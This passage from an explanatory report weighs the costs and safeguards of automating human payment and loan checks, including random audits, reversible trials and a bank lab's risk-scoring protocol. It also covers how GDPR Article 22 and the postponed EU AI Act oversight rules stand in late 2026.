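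A single company can compare losses on payments just above its approval limit with losses on those just below it. The payments should be similar except that managers check only the larger ones. The comparison fails if criminals know the limit and ask for slightly less. The company can avoid that problem by choosing at random which medium-sized payments a manager checks, then comparing the losses. However, it may take years to record enough frauds for a useful comparison, and few boards would agree to leave suspicious transfers unchecked for an experiment.

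### Safeguards and what they cost

The formula leaves out some of what a company loses by removing people. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), from Santander bank's AI lab, tries to account for these losses by scoring each role from 0 to 1 on four risks: the loss of unwritten knowledge, the loss of a backup when systems fail together, the chance that regulators will later require human oversight, and damage to trust. In the paper's example of a British loan-approval role, restoring human oversight would cost €200,000. The role scores 0.85 on regulatory risk, above the limit of 0.70, so the software may act only under human supervision.

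The weights reflect the lab's own judgment, and its test cases are simplified job profiles, so the protocol is more useful as a list of things to consider than as proof of what to automate. One of its rules also has a loophole. A process triggers a warning when software does at least 80% of the work, measured by time, but the warning disappears if regulation requires a person at some step, so even a nominal approval could be enough to remove it.

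In a reversible trial, the software releases some payments on its own while the managers stay on the staff. For the company that spends $300,000 a year on checks, keeping all its managers through a three-month trial costs $75,000. The company may also learn very little, because at 15 fraud attempts a year the software misses an average of 0.75 in three months, and there is a 47% chance that it misses none. To get a useful result, the company has to send realistic fake requests through the system.

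Having people review a random sample of the automated payments is cheaper. If managers call back on the riskiest tenth, 9,000 payments go out without review, and checking 5% of those costs $13,500 a year. But only 1.2 frauds a year are among the 9,000, so the sample would include one about every 17 years. Sampling therefore can't show that the software is safe against rare, expensive frauds, but it is a good way to find common errors, such as duplicate invoices and outdated bank details, and it gives managers practice.

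An end date requires staff time for the review, and a good arrangement can lapse because nobody prepared the case for keeping it. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues would re-evaluate automated roles every quarter and roles kept for people every year. They would also approve some automation only until a set date if they expect regulation to tighten by then.

The company would have to pay for an independent investigation, which might take a month. Waiting that long costs less than it seems to after a fraud. A month of checks by managers costs $25,000, and at 15 attempts the checks prevent $35,000 of fraud if managers still stop 70% of what the software misses. If deepfakes have cut that share to 20%, the company loses $15,000 by waiting, though it can reduce the loss by switching to call-backs during the investigation. The investigators should not work for the vendor or for whoever designed the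 payment process, which rules out many of the people who understand the process best.

Human review costs more if reviewers are to do more than click through decisions. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to notice their own fatigue and preserving their skills in the underlying work. These steps raise *c*, and the company should measure whether they raise *h* enough to justify the expense.

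### What EU law requires in late 2026

The law sometimes requires human involvement regardless of the result of the risk analysis. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if a contract makes the decision necessary, a law authorizes it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organization must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

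Article 22 may still apply when an employee approves whatever the software recommends. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Article 22 protects individuals, so it covers a refused loan or benefit but usually not a payment to a supplier company.

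The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. In March, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reported that a draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop that change. The Council agreed its position on the package on October 21, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* explains that the EU institutions will negotiate next. In late November, Duball's *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* still described the package as a set of proposals. The existing Article 22 therefore remains in force.

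The EU AI Act's requirements for human oversight of high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| High-risk system | When the requirements apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement | December 2, 2027 |
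| Products covered by Annex I and their safety components | August 2, 2028 |
| Systems already in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities, including those already in use | August 2, 2030 at the latest |

National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns organizations not to treat the delay as a general pause. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the AI Act does not affect the GDPR. A benefits agency with an older risk model may have until 2030 to comply with the AI Act, but it must comply with Article 22 of the GDPR now.

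The July amendment also weakened a duty that applies more widely. Organizations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, and now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

Once the high-risk rules apply, organizations that use these systems will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Payment screening will mostly fall outside the rules, because the Act's credit category excludes software for detecting financial fraud. But if a bank uses AI to assess loan applicants and its reviewers catch few of the system's mistakes, the bank won't be able to use their poor record as a reason to remove them. It will have to give them the time, information and authority to do better.
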